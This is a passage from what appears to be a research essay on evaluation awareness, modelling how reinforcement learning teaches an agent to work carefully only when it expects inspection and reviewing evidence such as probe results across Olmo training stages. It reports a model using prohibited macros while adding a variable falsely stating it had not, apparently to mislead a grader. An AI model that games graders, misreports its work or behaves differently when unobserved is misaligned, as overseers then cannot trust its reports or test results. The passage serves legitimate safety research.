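The best policy uses information about whether the grader will inspect the work. To see how training finds it, let C be +1 in inspected episodes and −1 in the others, and let the log-odds that the agent works carefully be a + bC. The number a is its general tendency to be careful, and b is how much it uses the cue. At the start b is 0, so the agent works carefully with the same probability p in both settings. The slope of the average reward with respect to b is then

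½ p(1 − p)(Δ₁ − Δ₀),

where Δ₁ and Δ₀ are the advantages of careful work in inspected and other episodes. With Δ₁ = 1 and Δ₀ = −0.5, the bracket is 1.5. For a, the formula has a plus sign in the bracket, which gives 0.5. Training therefore initially pushes the agent to use the cue three times as strongly as it pushes the agent to be careful in general.

If careful work has the same advantage in both settings, the bracket for b is 0, so ordinary gradient steps leave b at 0 however clearly the agent's activations represent the cue. A difference in reward between the settings leads the model to use information it would otherwise only encode.

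The agent benefits from using the cue only if the cue is reliable enough. Suppose the agent recognises each kind of episode correctly with probability q. When an episode looks uninspected, the expected advantage of working carefully is (1 − q) − 0.5q. This is negative only if q is above 2/3, so below that the best policy is to work carefully all the time. An agent that slowly improves at recognising inspection could therefore have little reason to act on it at first but a good reason later, even if its developers don't change how they reward it.

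The episodes in this example, like most reinforcement learning, involve no real users. They differ in what the grader checks. A model trained this way would learn to work out how it will be graded, and any difference in its behavior between tests and real use would be a side effect. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding about the purpose of a test better than it fits a simple switch between tests and deployment.

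If nearly every training episode looks artificial, training also includes few examples of real use, so the model gets little practice at behaving the same way in artificial and real settings. Similarly, the language networks trained only on past-tense sentences never had to give the same answer across tenses.

### Signs of this in real training

Consistent with this account, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that reasoning in which a model considers the test or the grader as well as the task increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, even without training on safety tests.

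In one example from its training, Claude Mythos Preview may have used information about being graded without writing any reasoning about it. The task prohibited macros, small programs that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated from its activations mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it.

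The researchers tested the influence of such information in a simpler setting. When asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 always gives one. When a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of the activation at the end of the formula and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They converted both versions of the description back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them, at that token only. This made Opus give odd numbers much more often than steering with random vectors did, and it always replied with just a number.

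This experiment is some of the best available evidence that a production model uses unspoken information about how it will be graded. The intervention changed the model's information about the reward without mentioning odd numbers, and the answers changed as one would expect from that information. But the prompt stated the reward outright, and small changes to the prompt could alter the behaviour. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can work out an unstated reward from subtle cues, which is harder.

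### Does post-training only sharpen what pretraining supplied?

In a rival explanation, reinforcement learning plays a smaller part. During pretraining, a model may already learn to distinguish tests from other text, and it may also learn from the many texts about how people test AI systems and how a well-behaved AI should respond. Post-training would then only make the model better at applying what it had learned.

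The Olmo models allow a partial check because their developers published a checkpoint from each stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could distinguish tests from real conversations in the base models, before any post-training. The probes' scores rose considerably with supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. The table shows how often the models' replies to MASK prompts contained any sign of evaluation awareness.

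| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe's direction followed a similar course. Most of it was present after pretraining, fine-tuning adjusted it, and the final stages left it almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those from later stages was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, far above the near-zero value for random directions. Among the later stages, the similarity was at least 0.998.

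This supports the rival explanation as far as the representation is concerned. However, the direction comes from prompts that explicitly mention users and evaluators, so it could have stayed the same because those words kept their meanings, even if the model learned to recognise subtler signs of a test.

The evidence about use is less consistent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering had a stronger effect on remarks about tests at each successive training stage. In the 32-billion model, the effect was strongest in the base model, weaker after fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and stronger again in the final reasoning model. Remarks about tests also became more common at that final stage, while the direction hardly changed. This could be because the last stage taught the model to use an existing distinction more, but a reasoning model also writes more before it answers, so it has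 more opportunities to mention a test.

Removing examples of evaluation awareness from the training data doesn't necessarily prevent it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers first filtered out every example that showed awareness of a test, but the model's evaluation awareness still increased during training. The model can't have been copying those examples, so either the rewards encouraged the awareness or the training brought out something the model already had.

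The two explanations are largely compatible. A model could learn the distinction in pretraining and start to act on it because of differences in reward. The models trained to write type hints are a clear case of both, since a direction from before the special training controlled a behaviour that only that training had taught. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is harder for the rival explanation to account for, because a model has little to work out when a sentence announces the test. Post-training could have changed how the newer model responds to that sentence, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

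If pretraining supplies much of the relevant knowledge, developers could try to withhold it. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering information about particular training environments, evaluations and oversight methods out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. The proposal relies mainly on conceptual arguments, and Cam's colleagues at the research group Geodesic are now working on experiments. Filtering could stop a model from recognising a published test by its wording. It would help less when a test simulates a company whose files contradict each other, because a capable model can notice the contradictions without having read about how developers test AI.
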